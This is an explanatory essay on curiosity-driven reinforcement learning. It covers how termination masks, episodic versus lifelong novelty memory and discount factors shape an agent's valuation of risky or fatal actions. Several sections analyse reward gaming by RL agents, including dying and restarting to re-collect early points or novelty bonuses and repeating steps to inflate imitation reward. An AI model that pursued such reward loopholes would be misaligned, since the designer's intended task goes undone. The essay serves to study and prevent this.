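# Episodic and non-episodic intrinsic returns in curiosity-driven agents

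## Curiosity bonuses, returns and the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) along with the next state. In a video game, the reward is usually points. Some games give points so rarely that an agent pressing buttons at random almost never scores, and without points it has nothing to learn from. Curiosity-driven agents therefore add a bonus to the game's reward whenever they encounter something new or hard to predict. The points are called the extrinsic reward, and the bonus is called the intrinsic reward.

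When a game ends, the agent starts again from the beginning and can keep collecting bonuses. A designer therefore has to decide whether bonuses from the next game should count when the agent evaluates a dangerous move in the current one. Researchers have disagreed about this, and their disagreement concerns how agents value future rewards.

### Returns, values and bootstrapping

An agent that chased only the next reward would never walk across an empty room to fetch a key. Agents instead maximise the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

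G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a delayed reward counts. Another 100 steps of delay reduce a reward's value to about 37% of what it was at γ = 0.99, and to about 90% at γ = 0.999.

An agent walks down a corridor of three squares, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The first two steps give no reward. The third gives 10 points and ends the game by dropping the agent through a trapdoor. The return from the first square is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. From the second square it is 9, and from the third it is 10. A square's value is the expected return from that square, and most agents train a network to estimate these values.

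The agent can improve its estimates before it finishes the corridor by bootstrapping. It adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the square it has just reached, using its current estimate of that value in place of the rewards it has not yet seen. If the third square is worth 10, the target for the second is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the target for the first is then 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

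The trapdoor is where this gets awkward. In practice the program puts the agent straight back at the start of the corridor, a square worth 8.1. If the update used that number, the target for the third square would be 10 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 17.29. That would raise the value of the first square, which would raise the third again, and the start would eventually settle at about 29.9. Standard practice is to multiply the next state's value by zero whenever the episode has terminated:

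target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(next state)

The factor in brackets is the termination mask. Formally, a game over sends the agent to a state that it never leaves and that gives no reward. In practice, designers use the mask because they usually want a high score within one play, whereas the 29.9 is the value of taking the coin and dying over and over. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn that if the return from game points continued past death, an agent could find a reward near the start, kill itself, and repeat.

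### Failure and time limits

Many episodes end without any failure. A simulated walking task has no natural end, and an agent may wander in circles forever, so researchers stop the agent after a set number of steps and reset it. The resets also give it more varied experience. Such a stop is an artefact of data collection, since the agent would otherwise have kept receiving rewards.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) called it a common mistake to treat timeouts like endings caused by the environment. Their learning target is the reward alone when the environment ends the episode, and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state otherwise, including at timeouts. They tested this on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, a reward of -1 for each move, and episodes that stopped after three steps. An agent that treated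 timeouts as real endings went to the closest goal, while one that bootstrapped at timeouts learned to go to the richer goal. On a simulated hopping robot, an agent that bootstrapped at timeouts learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of only 200 steps.

Cutting off the return at a time limit is right when the limit is part of the task, and the agent should then be able to see how much time remains. In a two-state example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump once for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a penalty of 1 at every later step. An agent that knows the time waits until the last moment to jump, because its return excludes penalties after the cutoff. Wherever a return is cut off, the agent ignores later rewards as well as later penalties.

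Programmers can easily confuse termination with truncation by a time limit. For years Gym, a standard toolkit of practice environments, reported both through a single signal, "done". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four tutorials that Google returned in July 2022 for DQN, a well-known algorithm, handled the difference correctly. Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, now return a separate signal for each. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* shows the wrong mask, 1 − done, beside the right one, 1 − terminated.

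Burda and colleagues used Atari games in which the player has several lives, and they did not end an episode when the player lost one. An episode ended when the game was over or after 18,000 frames. Below, "death" means the end of the game, unless the context makes clear that it means the loss of a single life.

### Where the bonus comes from

The oldest way to measure novelty is to count the agent's visits to each state. On the nth visit, the bonus can be 1/n or 1/√n. Both equal 1 on the first visit. On the hundredth, 1/n is 0.01 and 1/√n is 0.1, so the square root keeps a state attractive for much longer. The agent then trains on the sum r = e + i, where e is the game's points and i is the bonus.

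Counting visits is practical only when the list of states is short enough to store. In a video game, almost every screen differs from every other in some detail, so the list would be too long and nearly every count would stay at one. Pseudo-counts, an early solution, use a statistical model of the screens seen so far to estimate a count for a new screen from visits to similar ones.

Random network distillation (RND), the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, does without counts altogether. It begins with a neural network whose weights are random and never change. Given a screen, this target network outputs a list of numbers that mean nothing in themselves. A second network, the predictor, receives the same screen and has to output the same list. After each batch of play, gradient descent adjusts the predictor to reduce the squared difference between the two lists on screens from that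 batch. The bonus for arriving in a state s is that squared difference, where f is the target and f̂ the predictor:

i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

A screen unlike anything in the training data produces a large error and so a large bonus. Each further visit adds a training example, so the error and the bonus shrink.

Burda and colleagues checked the fading on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros, which represented familiar states, and a second digit, which represented rare ones. The error on new images of the second digit fell as the training set included more examples of it. In this test, ordinary gradient descent did not generalise well enough to copy the target perfectly. Because the target is itself a network, a good enough optimiser could in principle do so, and the error would then disappear on every screen in the game, including those the agent had never seen.

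An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static, because its error there never goes away. Predicting the random target network's output instead removes this source of endless bonus, because that output depends only on the current screen. The remaining error comes mostly from lack of experience, which is the kind worth rewarding. In one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with notoriously sparse rewards, the largest spike in prediction error came when the agent interacted with a torch it had never picked up before. Smaller spikes came with rarer events such as a narrow escape from an enemy or the loss of a life.

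The designer partly controls how fast the bonus fades. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on only a random quarter of the experience. Otherwise the predictor would have learned faster, and the bonuses might have vanished before the agent could learn to follow them.

Researchers still use RND. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for teams of agents, includes it as a representative exploration baseline, and *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small version for the same purpose. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the RND bonus in training without time-based resets.

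### Two things called "episodic"

RND trains its predictor from the first game to the last without resetting it between games, so an opening room that has appeared in ten thousand games yields almost no curiosity bonus in the next one. The predictor serves as the agent's novelty memory, the record that determines what counts as new.

In *Deep Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2018) divided the rooms of Atari games into a grid and gave the agent a reward of 1 for each tile it had not yet visited in the current game. They cleared the record of visited tiles at the start of every new game, so each tile could earn the reward again. To argue for this reset, they describe an agent that explores a hallway thoroughly, finds a locked door at the end, and only much later discovers the key somewhere else. If the record lasted across games, the hallway would no longer earn a bonus by then, and the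 agent would have little reason to carry the key back. Clearing the record restores the hallway's full bonus in each new game. Stanton and Clune acknowledge that the agent also earns a bonus for every dead end, in every game.

A second reason to wipe the memory between episodes is that doing so can sustain the bonus through training. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tracked both kinds of bonus through training on a set of dungeon-exploration tasks. The lifelong bonus shrank substantially, while the episodic bonus did not run out and even rose once the network that encodes the observations had stabilized.

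Researchers call a bonus of this second kind episodic. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) use the word this way in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning*, where global bonuses score a state against lifelong experience and episodic bonuses reward novelty within one trajectory and then reset. Burda and colleagues use the word to describe whether the return stops at game over. Their comparison of episodic and non-episodic intrinsic rewards uses the same predictor in both cases, and it keeps its training. Whether the bonus resets determines how large the next game's bonuses will be, and whether the return stops at game over determines if the agent takes them into account before it dies. A designer can combine these two choices in four ways.

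| | Return stops at game over | Return continues into the next game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Memory starts empty each episode** | A new game makes everything novel again, but those bonuses carry no weight in decisions before the death. | A new game makes everything novel again, and the agent counts on it. A game over brings a fresh supply of bonuses. |
| **Memory lasts for all of training** | Familiar rooms stay dull after a restart, and no later bonus counts, even one for a room the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested RND this way. | Familiar rooms stay dull after a restart, but the agent counts the new ones it can still reach in later games. Burda and colleagues preferred RND this way. |

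The upper right corner, where the memory resets each episode but the return continues, may reward the wrong behavior. If the first rooms are easy to cross and give the full bonus every episode, an agent could gain by dying as soon as it has collected those bonuses. The incentive is much weaker in the lower right corner, because the predictor has already learned the early rooms. An argument for letting the return continue with a lifelong memory may therefore not apply to a memory that resets.

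Some agents use both kinds of memory at once. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built a bonus from two parts. The first is an episodic memory, empty at the start of each episode, to which the agent adds a compact code for every screen it sees. A separate network learns this code by predicting which action led from one screen to the next, so the code tends to leave out whatever the agent cannot influence. The agent compares each new code with its nearest neighbours in the memory, turns the similarities into an approximate visit count n, and pays 1/√n. The second part is an RND error, which is lifelong. It enters as a multiplier that can never fall below 1 or rise above 5:

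bonus = (1/√n) × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here α is the RND error, rescaled so that an average error gives 1. On the fourth visit to a state in an episode, the first part of the bonus is 0.5. If the state is rare across all of training and α is 3, the agent receives 1.5. If the state is familiar, the agent still receives 0.5. Lifelong novelty can raise the bonus but cannot reduce it to zero, which is how the method keeps an agent exploring to the end of training. In *Never Give Up*, "episodic" describes the memory, which does not by itself determine the agent's column in the table.

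One of the paper's experiments shows that the memory need not be cleared at the end of every episode. On Montezuma's Revenge, with hand-built state descriptions, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues cleared it only after every third episode. Each level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open only one door. The agent learned to try a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes, since repeating an earlier one would have earned a smaller bonus.

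More recent work applies the same ideas to realistic 3D scenes. In *Remember to be Curious* (2026), an agent explores scanned houses while a reconstruction program builds a 3D model from its camera images. The agent earns a bonus when the model's rendering of the next view differs enough from the real view. The policy keeps a history of the images and actions so far, which lets it turn back towards a branch it has not yet entered. When the researchers limited the model to the last 64 frames, agents explored only locally, presumably because places that had dropped out of the model earned the bonus again. The "persistent" world model lasts for one episode, so the method belongs in the upper row of the table. Episodes last a fixed 1,024 steps and a collision only halts the agent, so the experiments don't address how much return an agent should lose by dying.

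When a game can kill the agent, the designer has to decide how a game over should affect expected curiosity bonuses, and the choice matters at every dangerous jump. An episodic intrinsic return applies the termination mask to curiosity as well as to points, so the expected bonuses drop to zero at game over. A non-episodic intrinsic return omits the mask, so the agent bootstraps from the first state of the next game. The intrinsic return it expects from that state is the restart value. A designer can mask the points but not the bonuses, as Burda and colleagues did by giving each reward its own value estimate. An agent that dies loses every bonus it could still have expected if the bonuses are masked, but only the difference between those bonuses and the restart value if they are not. That difference may come to little more than the time needed to get back to somewhere interesting.

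## How each convention prices a fatal gamble

### Two value heads

Discounted sums add up. An agent that receives points and bonuses has a total return equal to the return from the points plus the return from the bonuses:

R = R_E + R_I

Values add in the same way, so V = V_E + V_I. Burda and colleagues therefore give the agent's network two value heads. For each screen, the network outputs a probability for every action, a prediction V_E of future points, and a prediction V_I of future bonuses.

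A single value head gives one estimate of the next state's value, which the designer can only keep or discard in full at game over. Two heads let the designer treat the extrinsic and intrinsic streams differently at that point and give each its own discount factor. RND's defaults are γ_E = 0.999 and γ_I = 0.99. Burda and colleagues had expected a second head to help even when both streams stop at game over, but a single head did slightly better in that test, so the second head is useful only for letting the two streams follow different rules.

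Both heads learn by bootstrapping. The error at each step is the head's target minus its current estimate:

δ_E = e + γ_E × (1 − over) × V_E(s′) − V_E(s)

δ_I = i + γ_I × V_I(s′) − V_I(s)

The agent moves from state s to state s′ and collects points e and bonus i. The variable "over" is 1 at game over and 0 at every other step. Only the first line contains the termination mask, so after a game over, V_I(s′) is the restart value.

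*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives a formal basis for treating one event as an ending in the first line and an ordinary step in the second. It attaches the discount to the transition between two states. In White's example, an agent walks along a chain of three states, and stepping right from the third ends the episode. The usual description adds an imaginary terminal state. White instead has that step lead back to the first state with a discount of 0, which produces the same return and the same updates. A game over can then be a single jump back to the start, with a discount of 0 for points and γ_I for bonuses.

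The zero discount has to apply to the transition. If it applied to the start state, as White shows, an agent that walked back there alive would also lose the value of everything that followed. In a platform game, this would penalise the agent for returning to the first room on foot.

Only a game over triggers the mask, so the two conventions differ directly only on the last life. They can still differ indirectly on earlier lives if the screen shows how many remain, because an agent trained with the mask can then learn that having fewer is worse.

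Suppose the agent dies on its last life. The final step gives a bonus of 0.5, the intrinsic head's value estimate for the state before that step is 3, the restart value is 2, and γ_I is 0.99.

With the mask: δ_I = 0.5 + 0 − 3 = −2.5

Without the mask: δ_I = 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −0.52

Both errors are negative, so both make the fatal move less likely, but the masked error is almost five times as large in magnitude. The two differ by 1.98, the discounted restart value. If the restart value were above about 2.53, the unmasked error would be positive, and training would make the fatal move more likely.

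### From two errors to one action

The agent takes one action at a time, so the two streams must be combined before they can affect its behaviour. RND trains the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses an action's advantage, which is an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much the probabilities can change in each round of training.

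An advantage adds up the one-step errors from the action onwards, shrinking each by a further factor of γλ. For curiosity:

A_I = δ_I(now) + (γ_I λ) × δ_I(next step) + (γ_I λ)² × δ_I(the step after) + …

RND sets λ to 0.95. In an episodic stream, the mask removes the restart value at game over and also ends the λ-weighted sum of surprises. In a non-episodic stream the sum continues, so surprises early in the next game count for or against the move that ended the last one. With γ_I λ = 0.9405, a surprise ten steps into the new game has a weight of 54%, and one a hundred steps in has a weight of about 0.2%. Beyond that, the agent depends on the restart value.

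The pseudocode for RND simply adds the two advantages. The table of settings, however, gives the points a coefficient of 2 and the bonuses a coefficient of 1. Doubling a reward doubles its advantage, so the sum that PPO works with is effectively

A = 2A_E + A_I

Before combining the two streams, the program clips the points at each step to between −1 and 1 and divides the bonuses by a running estimate of how widely intrinsic returns vary. Later work keeps the same structure but uses other weights. *Adventurer* (2025), a curiosity method that scores novelty with a generative network, uses A = A_E + βA_I, where β balances exploration against points. *PPO RND* documents a later implementation that allows either stream to be episodic or non-episodic and gives both a default weight of 1. These defaults give points half the weight, relative to curiosity, that they had in the original.

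That weight affects how much dying lowers the combined advantage. If, in the example above, the extrinsic head's estimate V_E was 1 in the state before the death, and dying brought no points, then δ_E = −1, which counts double. With only one-step errors counted, the combined advantage of the fatal move is −4.5 if curiosity is masked and −2.52 if it is not. An agent that expects points therefore has a reason to stay alive under either convention. In a game where points are so rare that V_E is close to zero, the combined advantage depends on the intrinsic error alone.

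### The break-even chance

An agent on its last life stands on a ledge and can jump towards a room it has never entered. Burda and colleagues describe a human player attempting this kind of manoeuvre. The agent's jump succeeds with probability p and leads to a position worth G in future bonuses. If it fails, the game ends. Staying on the safe side is worth S, which is less than G. This example ignores points for now.

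For the episodic agent a failed jump is worth nothing, so the jump as a whole is worth pG. The agent should jump when pG > S, that is, when

p > S / G

For the non-episodic agent, failure leads to a new game. Assume that the early rooms are now so familiar that they pay nothing, and that the agent needs k steps to get back to the ledge. Once there, it can play safe for S. The delay shrinks this to dS, where d = γ_I^k. That is the restart value in this example, if the fatal step itself counts as one of the k. The agent should jump when

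pG + (1 − p)dS > S

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > S(1 − d) / (G − dS)

An agent that intends to jump again each time it returns to the ledge has the same threshold. Its plan is worth J = pG + (1 − p)dJ, and solving for J shows that J exceeds S under the same condition.

With G = 10 and S = 4, the thresholds come out as follows.

| Intrinsic return | γ_I | Steps back to the ledge (k) | Value of a failed jump | Lowest chance worth taking |
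| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episodic | any | any | 0 | 0.40 |
| Non-episodic | 0.99 | 10 | 3.62 | 0.06 |
| Non-episodic | 0.99 | 100 | 1.46 | 0.30 |
| Non-episodic | 0.99 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Non-episodic | 0.999 | 100 | 3.62 | 0.06 |
| Non-episodic | 0.999 | 500 | 2.43 | 0.21 |

At a threshold of 0.06, the agent will accept about 16 deaths for every success. This tradeoff is reasonable under its own objective, because each death sets it back only a short walk.

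The third non-episodic row is surprising because the unmasked agent is about as careful as the masked one (0.398 against 0.400, before rounding). At γ_I = 0.99, 500 steps of dull walking discount the ledge to almost nothing. RND repeats each action for four frames, so 500 steps is only about half a minute of play. With RND's default γ_I, removing the mask makes an agent noticeably bolder only if something interesting lies within the first few hundred steps of a new game. Deep in a level, the same agent should treat death much as an episodic agent does, unless there is something else interesting near the start of the game.

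The table holds G and S fixed so that only the treatment of death and the delay vary, but in a trained agent G and S would change too. Both are discounted sums, and a γ_I of 0.999 gives distant bonuses more weight in each. Without the mask, they also include whatever the agent expects to collect after a later death. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which discount factor leads to the best exploration.

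The threshold rises when the agent also has points at stake. Suppose an agent that is still alive, on either side of the gap, expects 1 unit of extrinsic return, which the coefficient doubles to 2. Staying safe is then worth 6 and a successful jump 12, but a failed jump still brings only the restart value, because the points are masked at death. If the restart value reflects safe play so far, the threshold for γ_I = 0.999 and k = 100 rises from 0.06 to 0.28. For γ_I = 0.99 and k = 100, it rises from 0.30 to 0.43, which is higher than the 0.40 of the episodic agent with no points at stake. An agent with the two-head design therefore keeps much of its ordinary caution in any game where it has already learned to score.

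### When dying pays

The walk back to the ledge is only one thing that can follow a restart. Let N stand for whatever intrinsic return the agent expects after a failed jump, discounted back to the ledge. The agent should jump when pG + (1 − p)N > S, and as long as G is larger than N, that gives

p > (S − N) / (G − N)

The episodic agent has N = 0, and the agent with the dull walk has N = dS. If the new game starts somewhere more promising, N grows and the threshold falls. With G = 10 and S = 4, the threshold is 0.25 at N = 2, about 0.08 at N = 3.5, and zero at N = 4. When N exceeds S, the threshold is negative, and the agent prefers even a jump that is certain to kill it over staying put.

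Restated for a single decision, the condition covers any fatal action in any state. Let b be the bonus on the fatal step and s₀ the first state of the next game. An agent that cares only about curiosity prefers to die when

b + γ_I × V_I(s₀) > the intrinsic value of the best action that keeps it alive

With the mask, the middle term drops out, leaving only b. If points are also at stake, the left side also includes twice any points the agent gets for dying, and the right side becomes the highest combined value among the actions the agent would survive, with points counted double.

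In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone, with no mask. For these agents, they describe death as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". More exactly, by the inequality, the agent should avoid death only if the restart is more boring than staying alive. It usually is, because the agent has seen the opening of the game more often than anything else. But an agent in a part of the game with nothing new left may prefer even the familiar opening.

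Consider an agent at the bottom of a dead end it has fully explored. The only unexplored branch in the game would be worth 8 on arrival, and it lies 60 steps from the start and 200 steps from the agent. At γ_I = 0.99, walking there directly is worth 0.99^200 × 8, or about 1.1, while dying and walking from the start is worth 0.99^60 × 8, or about 4.4. The size of the reward doesn't affect which option is better. If only one unexplored place remains, a purely curious agent gains by dying whenever the start is closer to that place than the agent is. A higher discount factor narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it (at 0.999, the values are about 6.5 and 7.5).

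An episodic agent cannot gain this way. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They model death as the end of all observations and rewards, and show that this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent never chooses certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it always does when a fatal action is available. The proof requires death to be permanent, which fails if the mask is removed, and the moment of death to give no reward, which fails if there is a bonus for dying.

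A designer can also choose something between the two conventions, such as White's "soft termination", in which the discount at the boundary is a small positive number instead of 0. In one demonstration, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, with extra penalties for turning. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi took the route there with the fewest turns, but then faced the wrong way and finished with a total of −8. With a discount of 0.1, it took the second leg into account and finished with −7.7. Soft termination would also let a designer count, say, half of the restart value. For the agent with γ_I = 0.99 and a walk of 100 steps, that moves the threshold from 0.30 to about 0.35.

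A fixed penalty c for each game over also adjusts the threshold. Subtracting c from the value of failure changes the threshold to (S − N + c) / (G − N + c). For the agent with a threshold of 0.06, a penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 0.19, and a penalty equal to N restores the episodic threshold of 0.40.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured this trade-off in simulated robots that earned ordinary task reward for moving forward. A robot that fell or flipped over returned to its starting position and received a penalty of 10. Some agents learned to maximise rewards across these resets, and others only up to the next reset. Each learned policy was then run for 10,000 steps. The agents that counted rewards after a reset reset more often in 13 of the 20 pairings of algorithm and robot, and earned more per step in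 16. The contrast was largest for the humanoid robot. With the soft actor-critic algorithm, it reset 163.5 times on average when later rewards counted and 1.4 times when they did not, and it earned 8.01 per step against 6.16.

Raising the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100 reduced the number of resets in 15 of the 20 pairings. For the same humanoid and algorithm, the average number of resets fell from 215.3 to 2.2, while the reward per step, excluding the penalty, barely changed. These results match the direction the threshold formula predicts, but they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in curious agents, because a running robot earns full reward again within moments of a reset, and that reward does not shrink with repetition.

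### Zero is a low value for what comes after

A value of zero at termination, which programmers often treat as a neutral placeholder, is neutral only if rewards average zero, as Kobayashi (2023) points out in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*. The agent learns to avoid termination when every reward is positive, because continuing is always worth more than zero, and to seek it when every reward is negative, because continuing is always worth less.

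Kobayashi tested this on a simulated double pendulum by shifting the rewards to be all positive or all negative. An agent trained with PPO and a termination value of zero averaged a return of about 5,501 with positive rewards and 36 with negative rewards.

Curiosity bonuses belong to the positive case. The RND bonus is a squared error, so it is never negative, and with an imperfect predictor it is seldom exactly zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent is rewarded for resembling an expert. If the reward is strictly positive and no reward follows the end of the episode, it acts as a survival bonus, whatever it was meant to measure. In the paper's three-state example, the expert takes two steps to the goal, but an imitator can get a higher return by going back and repeating the first step before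 finishing. At γ = 0.99, finishing directly is better only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

The threshold formulas show how strong this effect could be for a curious agent. Suppose the predictor never becomes perfect and leaves a residual bonus of 0.1 on every step, even on familiar screens. At γ_I = 0.99, an agent that stays alive indefinitely collects an extra 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. Under the mask, S rises from 4 to 14 and G from 10 to 20, while death stays at 0. The threshold therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.70, though the jump and the room beyond it are unchanged. Without the mask, the residual bonus continues after death, so it adds 10 to S, G and N alike, cancels out of (S − N) / (G − N), and leaves the threshold at 0.30.

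The masked agent's caution therefore depends partly on how much bonus it receives for doing nothing new. A designer who wants an agent to avoid death may welcome this caution, and Kobayashi considers it much safer to undervalue a failure than to overvalue it. But the level of caution then depends on the predictor's leftover error, which the designer did not set with danger in mind.

### Bonuses for dying, and bonuses that fade

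Everything so far has assumed that the failed jump itself pays no bonus. With a bonus of b at the moment of death, the threshold becomes

p > (S − b − N) / (G − b − N)

A bonus of 1 lowers the episodic threshold from 0.40 to 0.33, and the non-episodic one from 0.30 to 0.20 when γ_I is 0.99 and the walk is 100 steps. If b exceeds S, even a fully masked agent gains by dying. This is a real possibility, since Burda and colleagues recorded spikes in the bonus when their agent lost a life.

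A software detail can determine whether the last death of a game earns such a bonus. RND computes the bonus from the screen that follows the action. CleanRL's *Random Network Distillation (RND)*, the notes to a widely used reimplementation, records that two libraries return different screens after an action that ends the game. Version 0.23.1 of Gym returns the first screen of the next game, while EnvPool, up to version 0.6.4, returns the last screen of the old one. With Gym, the fatal step earns the bonus for an opening screen that the predictor has seen thousands of times. With EnvPool, it earns the bonus for the death scene, and the intrinsic head also bootstraps from that scene. CleanRL lists the mismatch as a bug that does not seem to affect performance. However, its benchmark on Montezuma's Revenge was a single run of about 250 hours and measured the score, which would not necessarily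 reveal a change in how often the agent dies.

Bonuses also shrink with repetition, and the effect on risk depends on which ones shrink first. While the agent keeps to the safe side of the ledge, S falls but G does not, because the agent has not seen the room beyond. If S drops from 4 to 2, the episodic threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and the non-episodic one, for γ_I = 0.99 and a walk of 100 steps, falls from 0.30 to 0.14. Both agents will then accept riskier jumps. After some successful jumps, the room becomes familiar and G falls too. With S back at 4 and G down to 5, the thresholds are 0.80 and 0.72, and neither agent has much reason to jump again.

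If every bonus shrinks in the same proportion, the thresholds do not change, because they depend only on ratios. The shrinking would still weaken curiosity relative to points, making an agent with points at stake more careful. RND's rescaling of the bonuses partly offsets this.

With a lifelong novelty memory, fading bonuses also limit how long an agent can gain by dying. Suppose a restart gives access to a place worth 6 on the first visit, S stays at 4, and the place's value falls with the square root of the number of visits. The second visit is worth 4.2 and the third 3.5, which is less than S, so the agent has reason to die for the place twice and then stop. In practice it may continue somewhat longer, because the intrinsic head learns from bonuses already collected and overestimates the restart value until it catches up with their decline.

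## The case for letting curiosity value continue past death

Burda and colleagues defend the unmasked return in both of their 2018 papers. When introducing random network distillation, they argue that an agent can still find novel states after a game over, and that the unmasked return is closer to how people explore games. In the *Large-Scale Study*, they argue that the end-of-episode signal can leak information about the task.

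### Knowledge outlives the episode

A game over sends the player back to the start, but the predictor, the policy (the part of the network that picks actions) and the value heads all keep their training. RND normally runs 128 copies of the game on one set of weights, so when one copy ends, the other 127 continue. Burda and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic return should reflect all the novel states the agent could still find, whether in one episode or several.

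Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a way to make this precise. They treat learning itself as a decision problem. Its state is a pair: the physical state s, and the history h of everything the agent has observed so far. With h₀ for the history of an agent that has learned nothing yet, the value of the pair splits in two:

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

The first term is the value of opportunity, or what the position would be worth to a complete beginner. The bracket is the value of information, or what experience adds. A game over moves s back to the start but keeps h and adds the death to it. The agent therefore loses its position but keeps its information, whereas the mask removes the value of both. V here counts task reward, and Lidayan and colleagues interpret novelty bonuses as a rough signal of the value of information.

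### Alice and the secret room

Burda and colleagues describe Alice, a video game player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She may well get a game over, but finding the room would greatly satisfy her curiosity. If Alice were an episodic agent, her return after a game over would be exactly zero, which might make her too risk-averse. The real downside of a game over is having to replay the opening, which presumably interests her less by now.

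The example is persuasive because a value of zero after death is plainly wrong for Alice, who will be playing again in a few seconds. The example also leaves out a benefit of failing, since a failed jump shows her where she misjudged it and should improve her odds on the next attempt.

How much the mask matters to an agent in Alice's position depends on the length of the replay. By the threshold formula, if the secret room is deep in the game, removing the mask does little for her at RND's default discount factor.

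### What the end-of-episode signal gives away

In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues tested how well agents could do with curiosity alone. They trained agents in 54 environments without extrinsic reward and used the game's score only to evaluate them. The experiment works only if the agent gets no other information about the task, but the end-of-episode signal provides some, because many games end when the player does badly.

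Rewarding an agent with +1 for every step it is alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, and longer games score more. At γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards add up to about 9.6 for an agent that will survive ten more steps and about 63 for one that will survive a hundred. If the rewards continued through the restart, they would add up to 100 in every state, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one state over another.

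A curiosity bonus that never quite reaches zero gives the agent a small reward for every step it survives. If the curiosity return is cut off at death, an agent may therefore score well at Breakout because it is rewarded for staying alive, and an experimenter would be wrong to credit curiosity. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal for this reason, and they say that earlier work without extrinsic rewards had neglected the problem.

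This is a good argument about how to run an experiment on pure curiosity, but it gives someone who only wants a high score no reason to remove the mask, because they should welcome the extra information. Removing the mask also doesn't stop the leak completely. The game's designers chose what happens after a death, and curious agents tend to avoid a restart that earns little bonus, so the bonus still gives them some information about failure.

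### Why points still stop at game over

Burda and colleagues still cut off the return from game points at death, so that the agent can't gain by repeatedly scoring early, dying and starting again. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key that gives points, and after rewards are clipped, the key counts as much as any later treasure.

Suppose an agent can score one clipped point, die, and return to score it again every 50 steps. If it keeps playing properly instead, it scores another point every 300 steps. With γ_E = 0.999 and no mask, the loop is worth about 20.5, measured from the first point, and proper play about 3.9. With the mask, the loop is worth only 1, less than proper play, because nothing after the death counts.

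Curiosity bonuses are much less vulnerable to this trick if the novelty memory lasts for all of training because, unlike points, they shrink each time the agent repeats it. Letting curiosity value continue past death also suits designers, who usually want curiosity to lead to discoveries throughout training.

Like masking, ending a trial at the first success stops an agent from collecting a prize and restarting to collect it again. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, where they trained a language model to solve puzzles and other tasks, counting task reward across episodes. Each trial gives the model up to three attempts at the same task. The return for an action includes the returns from later attempts, with a further discount of 0.6 for each attempt of delay.

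### Rewards learned over a lifetime

The bonuses so far were all designed by hand. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network to produce the intrinsic reward. They judged it by the lifetime return, which is the task reward an agent collects over the many episodes of its training.

Each lifetime starts with a randomly initialised agent and a random task. The reward network takes as input the entire history of the lifetime, including where episodes ended, and gives the agent a reward at each step. The agent learns from these rewards alone. After every five updates to the agent, the program calculates how the rewards influenced those updates and adjusts the reward network to increase the lifetime return. Tracing that influence through thousands of updates is infeasible, so a second network estimates the task reward still to come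 in the lifetime.

One of their small grid worlds shows why the horizon matters. The room contains three objects, and touching any of them ends the episode. Their values stay fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes but differ between lifetimes: A ranges from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. The average value is 0 for A and 0.25 for C, so C is the better choice for a single episode. Over a lifetime, the agent does better by trying A and C once each and then sticking with whichever has the higher value. Ignoring discounting, this gives an average total return of about 19, against 12.5 for always choosing C.

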